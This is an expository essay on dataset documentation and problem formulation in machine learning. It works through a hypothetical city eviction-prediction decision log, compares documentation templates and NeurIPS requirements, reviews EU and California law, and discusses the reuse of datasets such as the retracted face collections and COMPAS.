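The argument for this advice comes largely from *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* (Muller and Strohmayer, 2022). The essay draws on other people's studies to explain how data workers lose track of their own decisions, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

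Programmers forget things on purpose when they use a colleague's function without thinking about how it works, but they can usually open the source code later to find out. Muller and Strohmayer argue that forgetting in data science is mostly irreversible. If one worker fills in missing values with estimates, the next person to open the table cannot tell the estimates from the real values.

They describe seven stages: planning the measurements, choosing the data, cleaning them, deciding which records to keep, constructing features, labeling, and training and deploying a model. People at each stage concentrate on their own task and treat what they received from the previous stage as finished, so whoever trains the model takes the table as given. An analyst who removes unusual records may not know that a colleague estimated some of the values that make them look unusual.

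The problem itself changes at the bottom of this stack. Following Passi and Barocas, Muller and Strohmayer describe three versions of it, each of which the team has to translate into the next: a problem in the world, a problem in the business, and a data science formulation. In the tenants' case, people in the city are losing their homes. The housing office's problem is to find households that its limited help could keep housed, and the data team's is to predict eviction filings. The first translation leaves out tenants who need more than the two months' rent on offer, and the second leaves out those who move before their landlord goes to court. Someone who knows only the final version can't tell that either group was part of the problem.

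Bhardwaj and colleagues explain what goes wrong when creators write late by quoting the essay's remark that measurement plans tend to record conclusions instead of rationales. But a team writes a measurement plan at the start, to set out its data sources and expected results, so an early document can lack reasons too. If the city wrote only "Target: eviction filings" in January, the record would be on time but wouldn't explain why the city chose that target. An initial formulation therefore needs space for reasons as well as an early date.

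Some of the evidence in the essay comes from Jupyter notebooks, files in which analysts can write explanations next to their code. Rule and colleagues analyzed a million notebooks and found relatively few explanations, even though explanations are easy to add. The code is a poor substitute because analysts often try several contradictory treatments of the data, and a reader may not be able to tell which one they chose. In a study by Kery and colleagues, programmers wanted to know which of their own past questions had been unproductive, which a list of rejected alternatives would have told them.

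Muller and Strohmayer also collect fourteen definitions related to forgetting and sort them into three groups:

- "Modest silences" usually involve no bad intentions. Using a proxy in place of the real thing is one example. Another is ignoring the 0.1 percent of records that software can't read, even though they may all come from the same small group of people.
- "Silence as force" is more deliberate. The essay's main example is the boarding schools in former British colonies where thousands of Indigenous children died. The religious organizations that ran most of the schools kept records, but sealed them or sent them overseas.
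- "Ambivalent silences" can protect people as well as harm them. An Afghan translator burned the papers that proved he had worked for the United States, because the Taliban were looking for such people. He also needed those papers to get a visa.

The essay applies some of the same terms to ordinary events, such as a team discarding the minority view when its labelers disagree. That comparison seems strained, but it is useful to ask whether anyone benefits when a team forgets something. A log can prevent accidental forgetting. If an organization would rather people didn't know something, outsiders also need the power to demand the log. Some facts should stay out of the log. *Memory Undone* (2026), which describes work in progress on data systems, makes the similar point that forgetting can reduce complexity and remove harmful influences but can also silence people.

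### Separate documents with named owners

Hutchinson and colleagues offer a practical way to keep the reasons. Different people are responsible for each of the five documents in their scheme.

| Document | What it records | Key roles |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Intended and unintended uses, whose needs the team considered, and how it settled conflicts between them | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
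| Design document | How the team plans to meet the requirements, its assumptions and tradeoffs, and why existing datasets won't do | Design owner, subject experts, reviewer |
| Implementation diary | Decisions during the work, in order of date, with the reasons and any surprises | Implementation owner, data creators, labelers |
| Testing report | Whether the dataset meets each requirement, which requirements nobody tested, and what harm a hostile user could do | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
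| Maintenance plan | How the team will find and fix errors and outdated data | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

The initial formulation corresponds roughly to the requirements specification and the design document, if the team writes them before building anything. The creation scheme corresponds to the diary.

Hutchinson and colleagues insist on separating requirements from design so that people don't decide how to do something before agreeing on what they want. In their programming example, a requirement might be that a function returns a sorted list, while the choice of sorting method belongs to the design. For the city, finding tenants who are likely to lose their homes is a requirement, and using eviction filings is a design decision. If the city made filings part of the requirements, a test against those requirements could never show that filings were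 the wrong choice.

The diary works like code comments. Computer records can often show what someone did to a dataset, so the diary is mainly for recording why. A team could also use its task-tracking software, and block each decision until someone has justified it there.

Hutchinson and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that people have to answer for outcomes. It has three phases: someone shares information, a forum (whoever is entitled to an explanation) discusses it and asks for more, and the forum then imposes consequences. The documents serve the first phase. Each template has spaces for an owner's name and the dates of creation and last update. The requirements template also has a grid where people sign with their role and the date, and a list of later edits and who made them.

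If a tenants' group discovers that eviction filings miss most of the people who lose their homes, it can use these documents to find out who approved the use of filings and what that person knew at the time. Without them, the group may face what Helen Nissenbaum has called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that nobody seems responsible. The testing report also helps, because it compares the finished dataset with what the requirements owner signed. Hutchinson and colleagues say such tests should ideally give a simple pass or fail, and that difficulty designing one may mean the requirement was unclear.

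However, a name on a form doesn't oblige anyone to reply to a tenants' group. Inside a company, the owner may answer only to their own manager. Hutchinson and colleagues call this kind of visibility necessary but not sufficient for accountability, and they present a proposal with templates but don't test it.

### The tenants' decision log

An eviction filing is a landlord's request for a court to remove a tenant. Besides missing tenants who leave without one, filings include some who pay what they owe and stay. In the interviews, filings failed the test that the city had set in its purpose statement. Now suppose that the city had a budget deadline and used them anyway. Its log might look like this:

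| Date | Decision | Options considered | Reason | Who decided | Effect on the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Use an eviction filing within six months as the provisional target | Unpaid rent; stays in shelters | Only the public landlord shares rent records, and a shelter stay comes too late | Housing director | None, if the interviews support it |
| March 9 | Keep filings, although they cover only 28 of the 80 tenants who had to leave | Stop the project; survey tenants for a year | The city must spend the program's money by December | Housing director; the tenants' group objected | Narrower: the model will look only for tenants whose landlords may go to court. Advice centers will fill 200 of the 600 places with other tenants |
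| April 20 | Count a filing only if the case is still open after 30 days | Count every filing | One company made 400 of last year's 1,500 filings, and files whenever rent is five days late. Most of its tenants then pay | Lead analyst | None |
| May 18 | Remove 900 households that received emergency rent money | Label them as having no filing | Their landlords might have filed without the money | Lead analyst | None |
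| June 2 | Leave out about 3,000 households of lodgers | Find them through a survey | No register lists them | Data engineer; the housing director approved on June 30 | Narrower: the statement promised to cover everyone who rents |

At the end of the project, the city might publish a datasheet with this summary: "We created this dataset to help the housing office reach tenants at risk of eviction. It covers about 46,000 households and records whether the landlord filed an eviction case within six months that stayed open for at least 30 days. It leaves out lodgers and households that received emergency rent money."

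All of this is true, but someone who reads the log will know that a household without a filing isn't necessarily safe, and will use the dataset differently. Of the 80 interviewed tenants who had to leave, 52 had no filing against them, so the dataset would give them the same label as tenants who never had trouble with their rent. As with the hospital's bills, a held-out test wouldn't reveal this problem.

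The March entry also records that the city kept filings because it was short of time, not because it had decided they were a good measure. Another city with two years available should probably do the survey instead, and so should this one if it gets more money next year. Both cities might assume from the datasheet alone that experts had compared the options and preferred filings.

The same entry affects how people should use the model. The city reserved 200 of the 600 places for tenants whom the model would miss because they leave without a court case. A new manager who read only the datasheet might not know about the reserved places and might give all 600 to the households with the highest scores. Those tenants would then lose their only way into the program.

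Readers can also disagree with judgments recorded in the log. The lead analyst wrote that the 30-day rule had no effect on the purpose, but the rule gives a tenant who borrows money every month to stop a court case the same label as someone who always pays on time. The tenant who borrows is surely at risk of losing their home. A housing lawyer might notice this from the April entry and ask the city to reconsider.

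The interview result belongs in the datasheet, and a careful author could include everything else there too. But an author writing in the autumn would have to remember in detail what happened in March and be willing to tell readers that the city broke its own rule.

### When the formulation keeps changing

This assumes there is an initial formulation to record. But formulations shift throughout a project, as the car-finance case showed. Muller and Strohmayer point to other research in which teams trying to answer a question found that they had to replace it. Hutchinson and colleagues describe dataset development as a cycle in which people redefine the problem as their assumptions fail or their stakeholders change. If the problem never settles, it may seem arbitrary to call one version the initial one.

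Which version counts as the initial formulation is a little arbitrary, but a sensible choice is the one the team had in mind when it first made a commitment, for example by requesting records, hiring labelers or asking people for consent. This version doesn't need to be final or even well considered. The team can add later versions as dated amendments and leave the original text as it was.

Recording the first formulation separately is better than what usually happens, according to Muller and Strohmayer. They say data workers improvise when a source turns out to be too expensive or difficult to use. As the plan becomes less relevant, the workers are less likely to write down how and why they departed from it. The old plan is "overridden without being overwritten", so a reader who finds it may believe the team followed it.

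The team could write an amendment whenever it changes whom the dataset covers, what the target variable is, or which uses the dataset allows. By this rule, the city's 30-day requirement needed an amendment, and therefore the director's approval, because it changed the target. A new date format would need at most a diary entry, since people would stop reading amendments if every change had one.

Amendments can also make a gradual change look more reasonable than it is. The city began with everyone who might lose a rented home and ended with leaseholders whose landlords take them to court and keep the case open for a month. No single entry in the log made that change, and each has a decent reason. Someone should therefore compare the latest version with the first as well as the previous one. That person also needs enough authority to stop the project, since the housing director went ahead in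 March despite the log.

Some teams start with data and look for a problem afterwards. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that stakeholders may fit their requirements to an existing dataset instead of thinking about what they need. A city in this position could write, "We already had ten years of court records and wanted to find a use for them." If true, this is a good initial formulation, since readers learn from it that nobody chose the records because they were the best measure of anything.

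### A true history or a tidy account?

Software engineers have long disagreed about how much of a project's history its documentation should preserve. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, accept that nobody designs software in an orderly way, from the requirements to the finished program, because clients don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts halfway through, and everyone makes mistakes. They still recommend writing the documentation as if the designers had followed the ideal process, and correcting the early documents as the designers learn more. On this view, readers want to understand the product, and a history of its makers' confusion would get in their way. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a clean proof instead of the route by which they found it.

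Many readers of dataset documentation need only the current definitions. An analyst who joins the housing office next year needs to know what the label means now, and shouldn't have to work it out from five log entries, some of which modify earlier ones. A real project could easily have two hundred entries, and very few people would read them all.

A tidied account can still include the reasons for decisions. Parnas and Clements also want designers to record the alternatives they rejected and why, so that the people who maintain the software can look this up later. Their version of the city's documentation would still mention unpaid rent and the tenant survey, but it would omit the order of events. A reader would learn that the dataset is for tenants whose landlords may go to court, but not that the city adopted this purpose two months into the project, after a disappointing result.

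The reader needs dates to find out whether the city changed its purpose to suit its data, because the court records would look exactly the same whether the city had always wanted to help tenants in court or had settled for it in March. Preregistration depends on dates for the same reason. The order of the work doesn't matter for some other checks, because a proof is valid however the mathematician found it, and engineers can run a program to see whether it meets its specification.

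The tidy account is better for new staff and for people deciding whether and how to use the dataset. The history is better for auditors, for people who want to know why the dataset leaves them out, and for a later team checking whether an old reason still holds. The city could publish the tidy account and link each important choice in it to the matching log entry, for the few readers, such as a lodger's lawyer, who might want the history.

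### What a log costs

A short log takes little time to write. If each of the city's five entries took fifteen minutes, the whole log took an hour and a quarter. The discussions behind the entries took longer, but the city needed most of them anyway. Recording every correction to every household by hand would take far more time.

Muller and Strohmayer suggest leaving that part to software, which could attach a history of changes to the table, so that people would only have to add a reason where one mattered. They also propose a tool that counts the people a worker has excluded, grouped by characteristics the worker chooses in advance, and sends a warning if the number passes a limit. With a count by income, the lead analyst might have noticed in May that removing the 900 households excluded many of the city's poorest tenants.

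The person who writes an entry often isn't the one who benefits. Hutchinson and colleagues expect documentation to help most during maintenance, when the original staff may have left or forgotten what they did. They therefore want organizations to treat writing requirements as a key task and reward it, so that it doesn't become an extra burden on busy people. They also say researchers need to study the costs and benefits of documenting datasets in practice. Staff who get no time or credit for the log may well fill it in just to satisfy a rule. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention this danger as a limitation of their audit, which could examine only what creators had written down.

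Legal exposure is harder to estimate, and Hutchinson and colleagues leave liability out of their scheme. A lawyer for someone who lost their home could learn from the March entry that the city knew about the weakness of filings and set its own rule aside. The city's lawyers might understandably prefer the datasheet. But the same entry is evidence that the city tested its label, considered a survey, and reserved places for tenants whom the model would miss, all of which would be hard to prove from memory five years later. The balance depends partly on which internal records a court or a member of the public can demand, so the team should get legal advice before it writes the first entry. If staff expect every entry to end up in court, they will write bland ones, and the log will become as tidy as the datasheet.

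Confidentiality is easier to manage, because the city doesn't have to publish everything it records. It could keep the full log for auditors and publish a version that doesn't name the company behind the 400 filings or describe any tenant closely enough to identify them. It should mark each removal so that readers know there is more to ask for. Businesses may want to withhold much more. Muller and Strohmayer point out that some companies keep whole products opaque, saying they need to protect their intellectual property, even when those products influence decisions about bank loans or criminal justice. A company can usually explain why it chose a target without revealing how its model works, so trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding an initial formulation.

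The staff also have an interest in privacy. Muller and Strohmayer want the history of changes to provide "transparency but not surveillance". They suggest that workers could review their own edits, while colleagues and managers would see only that someone had changed the data. This seems to conflict with Hutchinson and colleagues' call for named owners, but the two ideas can apply to different decisions. The housing director had the authority to narrow the program's purpose and should answer for that decision by name, while a clerk who corrects misspelled addresses does not need to be identified.

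## What documentation templates and laws ask for

Nobody required the city to keep its decision log, and few standard forms would have prompted it to. We can compare the common templates by whether they include questions about why a dataset exists, how its creators turned the problem into a dataset, and which alternatives they rejected.

### Five common templates

Datasheets cover the first point well. Gebru and colleagues ask what purpose and task the team created the dataset for, whether it fills a specific gap, on whose behalf they created it, and who paid for it. A reader might learn from the answers that an insurer had commissioned a hospital's data.

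The form covers the translation in less detail. Creators state whether each example has a label and, if so, describe it. The hospital could simply write "total medical spending in the following year." Creators have to explain any split they recommend between training and test data, but not their choice of label.

Another question comes closer, requiring creators to say whether they observed the data directly, got them from people's own reports, or inferred them from other data. In the last two cases, they also have to say whether anyone verified the data. This would cover labels that annotators guessed from photographs. But the hospital can observe its bills directly, so it could truthfully skip the part about verification. The question doesn't cover the hospital's inference that bills reflect need.

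Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement opens with a "curation rationale" explaining which texts the creators selected and what they hoped to achieve. It then describes the language variety, the speakers and the annotators. These details help readers judge whether a system trained on the texts will work for other speakers. However, a team that labels online comments as "toxic" could explain how it picked the comments and who labeled them without defending its definition of toxicity.

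Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, are structured summaries for the people who work with a dataset over the life of a project. Google's template has headings for the dataset's purposes, the problem it addresses, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Google's *plan your narrative* worksheet for card authors recommends starting from the decisions readers need to make. This is good advice for documenting how a problem became a dataset, because a second hospital can't decide whether to train on the data until it knows what the bills stand for. But the template has no heading for the choice of target, so the card's author has to think of that reader without being prompted.

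Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, has its own cards for documenting them. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes these cards together with those for GEM, a project on text generation. It treats datasets as the result of subjective choices and calls for authors to state the decisions that led to a dataset and the context in which they made them. Those decisions include problem formulation. But authors write in free text, so what they provide may range from a long explanation of the target to a single line about motivation.

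The core fields of Croissant, the machine-readable format mentioned earlier, describe files and columns so that search engines can find a dataset and software can load it. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) adds Croissant-RAI, a vocabulary of 20 properties. These cover how creators collected and labeled the data, known biases and limitations, and recommended uses, but none is for problem formulation.

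One of the paper's examples is a dataset of satellite images of land burned by wildfires. Its entries list the satellite product, the group whose maps supplied the labels, and the manual checks. This creation scheme is useful, but it leaves out whether the creators wanted to help firefighters, insurers or ecologists, who might each draw the edge of a burned area differently.

| Template | Does it ask why the dataset exists? | Does it ask how creators translated the problem? | Does it ask about rejected alternatives? |
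|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes: purpose, task and gap | Barely: a description of the label, with no reason for it | No |
| Data statement | Partly: the goals in selecting texts | No | No |
| Data card (Google) | Yes: purposes and the problem addressed | Not directly | No |
| Data card (Hugging Face and GEM) | Yes | Partly: the decisions behind the dataset, in free text | Not specifically |
| Croissant with Croissant-RAI | Partly: recommended uses | No | No |

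A conscientious team can put all three answers in any of these, since even Croissant has text fields. Hutchinson and colleagues' separate documents have more obvious places for them. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and none of the five forms in the table includes a direct question about what else the creators could have predicted.

### The Toronto rubric

The University of Toronto group's rubric does ask. It is a scoring guide for other people's documentation, though creators can also use it while they build a dataset. The version that Bhardwaj and colleagues published in their first 2024 paper has two elements under the heading "scope":

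| Element | Minimum standard | Standard of excellence |
|---|---|---|
| Context, purpose, motivation | The documentation discusses the problem domain, the problems the dataset addresses, their relevance, and "the need for a new dataset in comparison to existing datasets" | It states "how the dataset can be reused beyond its original context" |
| Requirements | It states "how the problem was formulated and how the dataset creation plan was generated" | It reflects on how the creators' formulation "introduces intrinsic biases", and it describes other ways they could have formulated the problem besides the one they finally chose |

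Intrinsic biases are, roughly, those that come from the creators' own decisions.

The minimum standard is easy to meet. Under the instructions, evaluators pass any discussion of an element, whatever its length, type or quality, and fail only documentation that doesn't discuss it at all. For the tenants' dataset, "We treated this as a problem of predicting eviction filings and planned to use court records" would probably pass, although it gives no reason for choosing filings.

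The standard of excellence is stricter. A team gets a "full" score only if it covers everything in the column and a "partial" score if it covers some of it. If the city added that it had considered unpaid rent, it would get a partial score. For a full score, it would also have to discuss how predicting filings biases the dataset against tenants who leave without a court case.

Bhardwaj and colleagues defend the generous pass mark by saying they want to find out whether creators thought about an element at all, and to make that thinking visible to people who might reuse the data. That is reasonable for a first survey of the field, but a pass on "requirements" is weak evidence that a reader could understand how the real-world problem became a dataset.

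The top standard for the first element also fits poorly with a narrow purpose statement. A team meets it by describing further uses for the dataset, but the most valuable part of the city's statement may be its list of forbidden uses.

Before their larger audit, Bhardwaj and colleagues cut the rubric from 19 elements to 18, dropping "integrity", and refined the criteria for 13 of them. They still describe the two scope elements as having a creation plan and addressing intrinsic biases, so the main requirements seem to have stayed the same.

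### What NeurIPS now requires

In its 2024 call for datasets, NeurIPS encouraged authors to use Croissant, a machine-readable documentation format. By 2025, it required a Croissant file. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), software could retrieve the file for 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the datasets track that year. Of the 71 other papers, 69 had no public web address for a dataset.

Structured files appeal to a conference that has to check many submissions. NeurIPS (2025) reports that the track had 1,995 submissions and 2,680 reviewers that year. But a valid file can contain very little about why a dataset exists. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the conference's rules, despite progress, still focus mainly on descriptive metadata.

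The 2026 rules for the track, which the chairs renamed "Evaluations and Datasets", ask for more. The NeurIPS call for papers tells authors to explain what claims their contribution supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. Authors must also fill in a minimum set of responsible-AI fields in the Croissant file. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) say in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that this information helps researchers understand when and how they can use the data.

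These eight fields cover limitations, biases, personal information, use cases, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets, and the collection and processing of the data. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, leaving them out may be grounds for rejection.

The field for use cases comes closest to problem formulation. Authors must say which real-world concept the data are meant to measure and give evidence that the data capture it reliably. They must also list which uses they have validated and which they have not. If the hospital submitted its bills as a dataset for finding the sickest patients, it would have to name health need as the concept and show that cost tracks it. No other compulsory field discussed here requires both the concept and the evidence together.

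How much this achieves depends on what counts as evidence. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for the fields, suggests benchmark results from several models, expert checks of the labels, human baselines or an independent audit. Benchmark results would not have helped the hospital, because a model can predict bills accurately even if bills are a poor measure of need. Experts who checked the labels against the billing system would also have found them correct. An audit that compared the bills with blood tests might have revealed the problem, so a reviewer should check which kind of evidence the documentation gives.

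The rules don't require a history of the formulation. The editor does want authors to document "the full chain of decisions and actions" behind a dataset, but the listed activities cover only the creation scheme: collection, filtering, preprocessing, annotation and quality review. No field covers who chose the target, what the team first wanted to predict, or what it rejected. A team that swapped targets halfway through, as Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees sometimes did, could complete every field honestly without mentioning the swap.

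The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines say that authors should explain how others can use a dataset in evaluations, and that a dataset without such a role doesn't meet the bar for originality. Reviewers receive an automated report on whether the required metadata are present, but are instructed to judge the content themselves. Empty or placeholder text can lead to rejection without further review. A reviewer who knows the subject could therefore ask why the authors chose one target over another, even though the metadata form has no field for the reason.

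### What fits in a field and what needs prose

Croissant's designers wanted to fix a real weakness of datasheets. Jain and colleagues complain that most documentation is in ordinary language with no standard structure, so software can't easily process it. Yet 19 of their 20 properties hold text, including the number of labels per item. The exception is the period of data collection. Software can find the paragraph about bias in any Croissant file, but a person or a language model still has to interpret it.

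A structured field works well when everyone can agree on what the answer means and a program can do something with it. A license, a date, a web address for a source dataset, or a yes-or-no answer about synthetic data all meet this test. Parts of a problem formulation do too. The city could record these as separate fields:

- Construct: risk of losing a rented home
- Target variable: eviction filing still open after 30 days
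- Time horizon: six months
- Date of the initial formulation: January 12
- Alternatives considered: unpaid rent; shelter stays
- Decision log: a link to the full text

A researcher could then search for every dataset that uses eviction filings as a target, or list those with no stated construct. A conference could automatically check that the formulation date is earlier than the start of data collection. Croissant-RAI doesn't have these fields, but a future extension could add them without much difficulty.

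The reasons need to be written in prose, because a menu of standard reasons, such as "data unavailable", would leave out useful detail. For example, "Only the public landlord shares rent records" explains why the city decided against using unpaid rent, and another city with a different law could see at once that the reason doesn't apply there. Prose can also express doubt or disagreement, such as the tenants' group's objection in March.

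*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), a guide to building datasets, gives an example that calls for both kinds of answer. For a video dataset about recognizing emotions in faces, it suggests documenting whether annotations are categories or numbers, which can be selected from a menu, and what biases the choice of participants and annotators might introduce, which takes an explanation. A more important question than either, whether a smile is good evidence of happiness, would also take an explanation.

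A documentation field also needs one agreed meaning. Croissant-RAI intended its use-cases field for recommended uses, with suggested values such as "training" and "testing". NeurIPS now uses the same field for construct validity. A program that collects this field from thousands of datasets will find one-word answers in some and arguments about measurement in others. Separate fields for the uses and the validity argument would avoid this.

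### European law: purposes, assumptions and reasons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, whether or not anyone uses it for machine learning. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. The law allows some later processing for research and statistics, with safeguards.

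This rules out the vaguest purpose statements. In 2013, European data protection authorities wrote in guidance on the GDPR's predecessor that "future research" is usually too general without more detail. But a purpose can be specific without revealing how the problem was translated into a dataset. "To decide which patients receive extra help from nurses" would probably be specific enough, and a hospital could write it without mentioning that it will rank patients by cost.

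The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many tools for hiring and for judging creditworthiness. Article 10 requires the provider (the company that develops such a system or has it developed) to follow suitable practices for managing its training, validation and test data. These practices must cover design choices, the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, labeling and cleaning, assumptions about what the data measure and represent, possible biases, and gaps in the data.

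Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation for a system to include the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the system is designed to optimise for". It uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data.

For the employer in the hiring example, an adequate entry might read: "The system ranks applicants by the sales we expect them to make in twelve months. We assume that people who sell more are better employees. We collected the sales figures to calculate commission. We used them because only two offices keep supervisors' ratings." The first sentence answers the question about what the system optimizes for. Both provisions bear on the second, Article 10 covers the third, and the fourth gives the rationale. Neither provision expressly requires the employer to list every target it rejected, although it is hard to explain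 a choice properly without describing the alternatives.

The Act therefore comes closer to requiring an account of the translation than any of the five forms in the first table, but it has limits. A provider must complete the documentation before putting the system on the market, which may be years after it collected the data, so it could still write the rationale with hindsight. The duties also fall on providers of high-risk systems, not on everyone who publishes a dataset. A company that trains a hiring tool on someone else's data has to explain assumptions that the original creators may never have written down.

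The third limit is that these rules don't apply yet. Most of them were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 that developers make available to Californians.

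The law lists twelve items for the summary. Most are descriptive, such as the sources of the data, roughly how many data points there are, whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. Two concern purpose. The developer must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and explain why it cleaned or modified them. For labeled data, the developer must describe the types of labels but doesn't have to say why it chose them.

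A developer can meet the first of these purpose requirements with a sentence like "These texts help the system answer questions in many languages." Such a general statement may be unavoidable for a model with thousands of uses. The law doesn't cover the hospital's cost model or the employer's sales model, where a bad proxy can determine who gets help or a job, because these models don't generate content.

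Even these summaries have led to a lawsuit. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its supposed secrets only in general terms. The court did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

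### Publishing and keeping records

Publication and record-keeping duties serve different readers. Under AB 2013, anyone can read the summary. The AI Act's technical documentation is mainly for the authorities, and providers must keep it available to them for ten years after the system goes on the market. The GDPR includes elements of both. Organizations must generally tell people why they are processing their data, and most must keep internal records of those purposes that a regulator can ask to see.

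| Law | What people outside the organization can normally read | What a regulator can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The purposes of processing, which organizations must tell the people whose data they use | Records of processing, including its purposes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | For most of the uses that the Act lists itself, an entry in a public database, including the intended purpose | Technical documentation with design choices, their rationale, and assumptions about the data |
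| AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the content used for training | Fuller technical documentation of the model |
| AB 2013 | A high-level summary of the training data | The law is about the public summary and sets up no separate file |

The most informative records are therefore the hardest for the public to see. Once the postponed rules apply, a rejected applicant in the EU could learn from the database that a tool ranks people for sales jobs. But the employer's reason for using sales figures to measure performance, that most offices kept no ratings, would be in a file for the authorities. The applicant might be the most likely to notice that sales depend on territory, and an official with hundreds of files to check could easily miss it.

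There are good reasons to keep some of this material private. A provider will write more frankly about a system's weaknesses if its competitors can't read the file, and some details could help people cheat the system. But these reasons hardly apply to the four sentences in the employer's entry. Since the employer would have to write them for the regulator, it could add them to a public datasheet with almost no extra work.

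## What happens to a dataset's purpose when it is reused

Even if the employer publishes its reasons in a datasheet, many people who later use the sales data will never see it. They may get the data from a colleague or as part of a larger collection. The purpose can get lost this way even when everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose the city publishes its eviction dataset with full documentation. A university group downloads the table, adds tables from nine other cities and shares the result. The first city counted a filing only if the case was still open after 30 days, but the others counted every filing, so the same label now means two things. The group also renames the column "housing instability." A second team adds guesses about each tenant's ethnicity to study discrimination. Other researchers start using the table to compare algorithms, and it becomes a standard test, or benchmark. Eventually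 a company uses it to train a tool for screening rental applicants. The city's purpose statement prohibited this use, but the university group had copied only the table and not its documentation.

### Borrowing between research communities

Researchers often use datasets that someone made for a different task. To find out how often, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a website that listed machine-learning papers with their datasets and tasks. For each of 133 tasks, such as image generation, they calculated

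adoption proportion = B / (B + O)

where B is the number of papers using datasets borrowed from other tasks and O is the number using datasets that someone made for this task. If 30 papers borrow and 10 do not, the proportion is 75 percent.

The analysis covered 960 datasets and 20,747 papers. In the median task, datasets made for other tasks accounted for 57.8 percent of dataset use. The median was 71.9 percent for computer vision tasks and 27.4 percent for language processing tasks. In image generation, 7.49 percent of papers tested their models on datasets made for that purpose.

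In the median task, 62.5 percent of the different datasets in use were made for that task, but researchers used them less than those borrowed from other tasks. More than half of all dataset use involved datasets from twelve institutions.

A borrowed dataset may suit its new purpose. Researchers created ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, for recognizing and locating objects, but someone who wants a model to generate pictures may not care much about the labels. Koch and colleagues say that the harm from high adoption is still unknown. Their figures also combine datasets relabeled for a new task with datasets reused unchanged. Relabeling can be a careful way to change a dataset's purpose. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* gives the example of First Impressions V2, whose creators kept the original recordings but added transcriptions and an "interview" variable for research on explainable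 machine learning.

The Papers With Code data end in 2021, but a recent study of a narrower field also found a lot of reuse. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports that 116 of the 172 open datasets in its sample of education research came from earlier publications.

### Face datasets after retraction

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed three datasets of faces and people. They collected papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives (models trained on the data and altered versions of it), then examined a sample of 946 to see which data each one used.

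| Dataset | Original aim | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (2007) | Studying face recognition with ordinary news pictures | Companies advertised their products' scores on it, and in 2019 its website added a warning against this |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | Recognizing celebrities, with no specific application | Companies linked to mass surveillance used it, and Microsoft withdrew it in April 2019 |
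| DukeMTMC (2016) | Tracking people across several cameras, for uses such as "sports, security, or surveillance" | Companies linked to mass surveillance used it, and its creators withdrew it in April 2019 |

Withdrawing the datasets did not stop people from using them. In 2020, the sampled papers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The samples covered about a fifth of the papers found, so the totals were probably around 270 and 365. Most of this use involved derivatives, which other people had made and did not withdraw. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy separately found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

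A derivative dataset can serve a different purpose from the original. Of the 41 derivatives Peng and colleagues examined, 21 enabled a new application that raised ethical questions. For example, someone added face masks to the pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that developers could work on recognizing masked people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics say masked-face recognition violates the privacy of people who want to hide their faces. Seven derivatives added labels for traits such as gender, race or "attractiveness."

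The documentation often disappeared before the data did. After MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were retracted, their licenses were no longer officially available, but copies of the images were still available. Peng and colleagues also looked at how people store and cite 38 datasets. None had a stable identifier, and three could not be found. Only six of 60 sampled papers included a link to the data or other access information.

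Lost documentation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. DukeMTMC's creators had named surveillance as a possible application, so the companies that used it for surveillance were following the stated aim. The problem was that the footage showed people on a university campus who had not consented. An ethics board might have objected if it had read that aim before filming began.

The study covers three influential datasets, two of which were chosen partly because their creators had retracted them, so it doesn't show what happens to a typical dataset. Its counts are also probably too low, because there is no systematic way to find every derivative.

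### Court records as a test of fairness

The COMPAS dataset changed purpose twice. It began as records from Broward County, Florida, where COMPAS scored defendants in 2013 and 2014. The news organization ProPublica combined the scores with public criminal records to investigate whether the tool was biased. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) recounts the main finding, that COMPAS overestimated risk more often for Black defendants (45 percent) than for White defendants (23 percent).

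ProPublica then published the dataset, and computer scientists began using it to test algorithms meant to make predictions fairer. The dataset was free, concerned real people and included their race and sex. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argued that it was a poor choice for this purpose.

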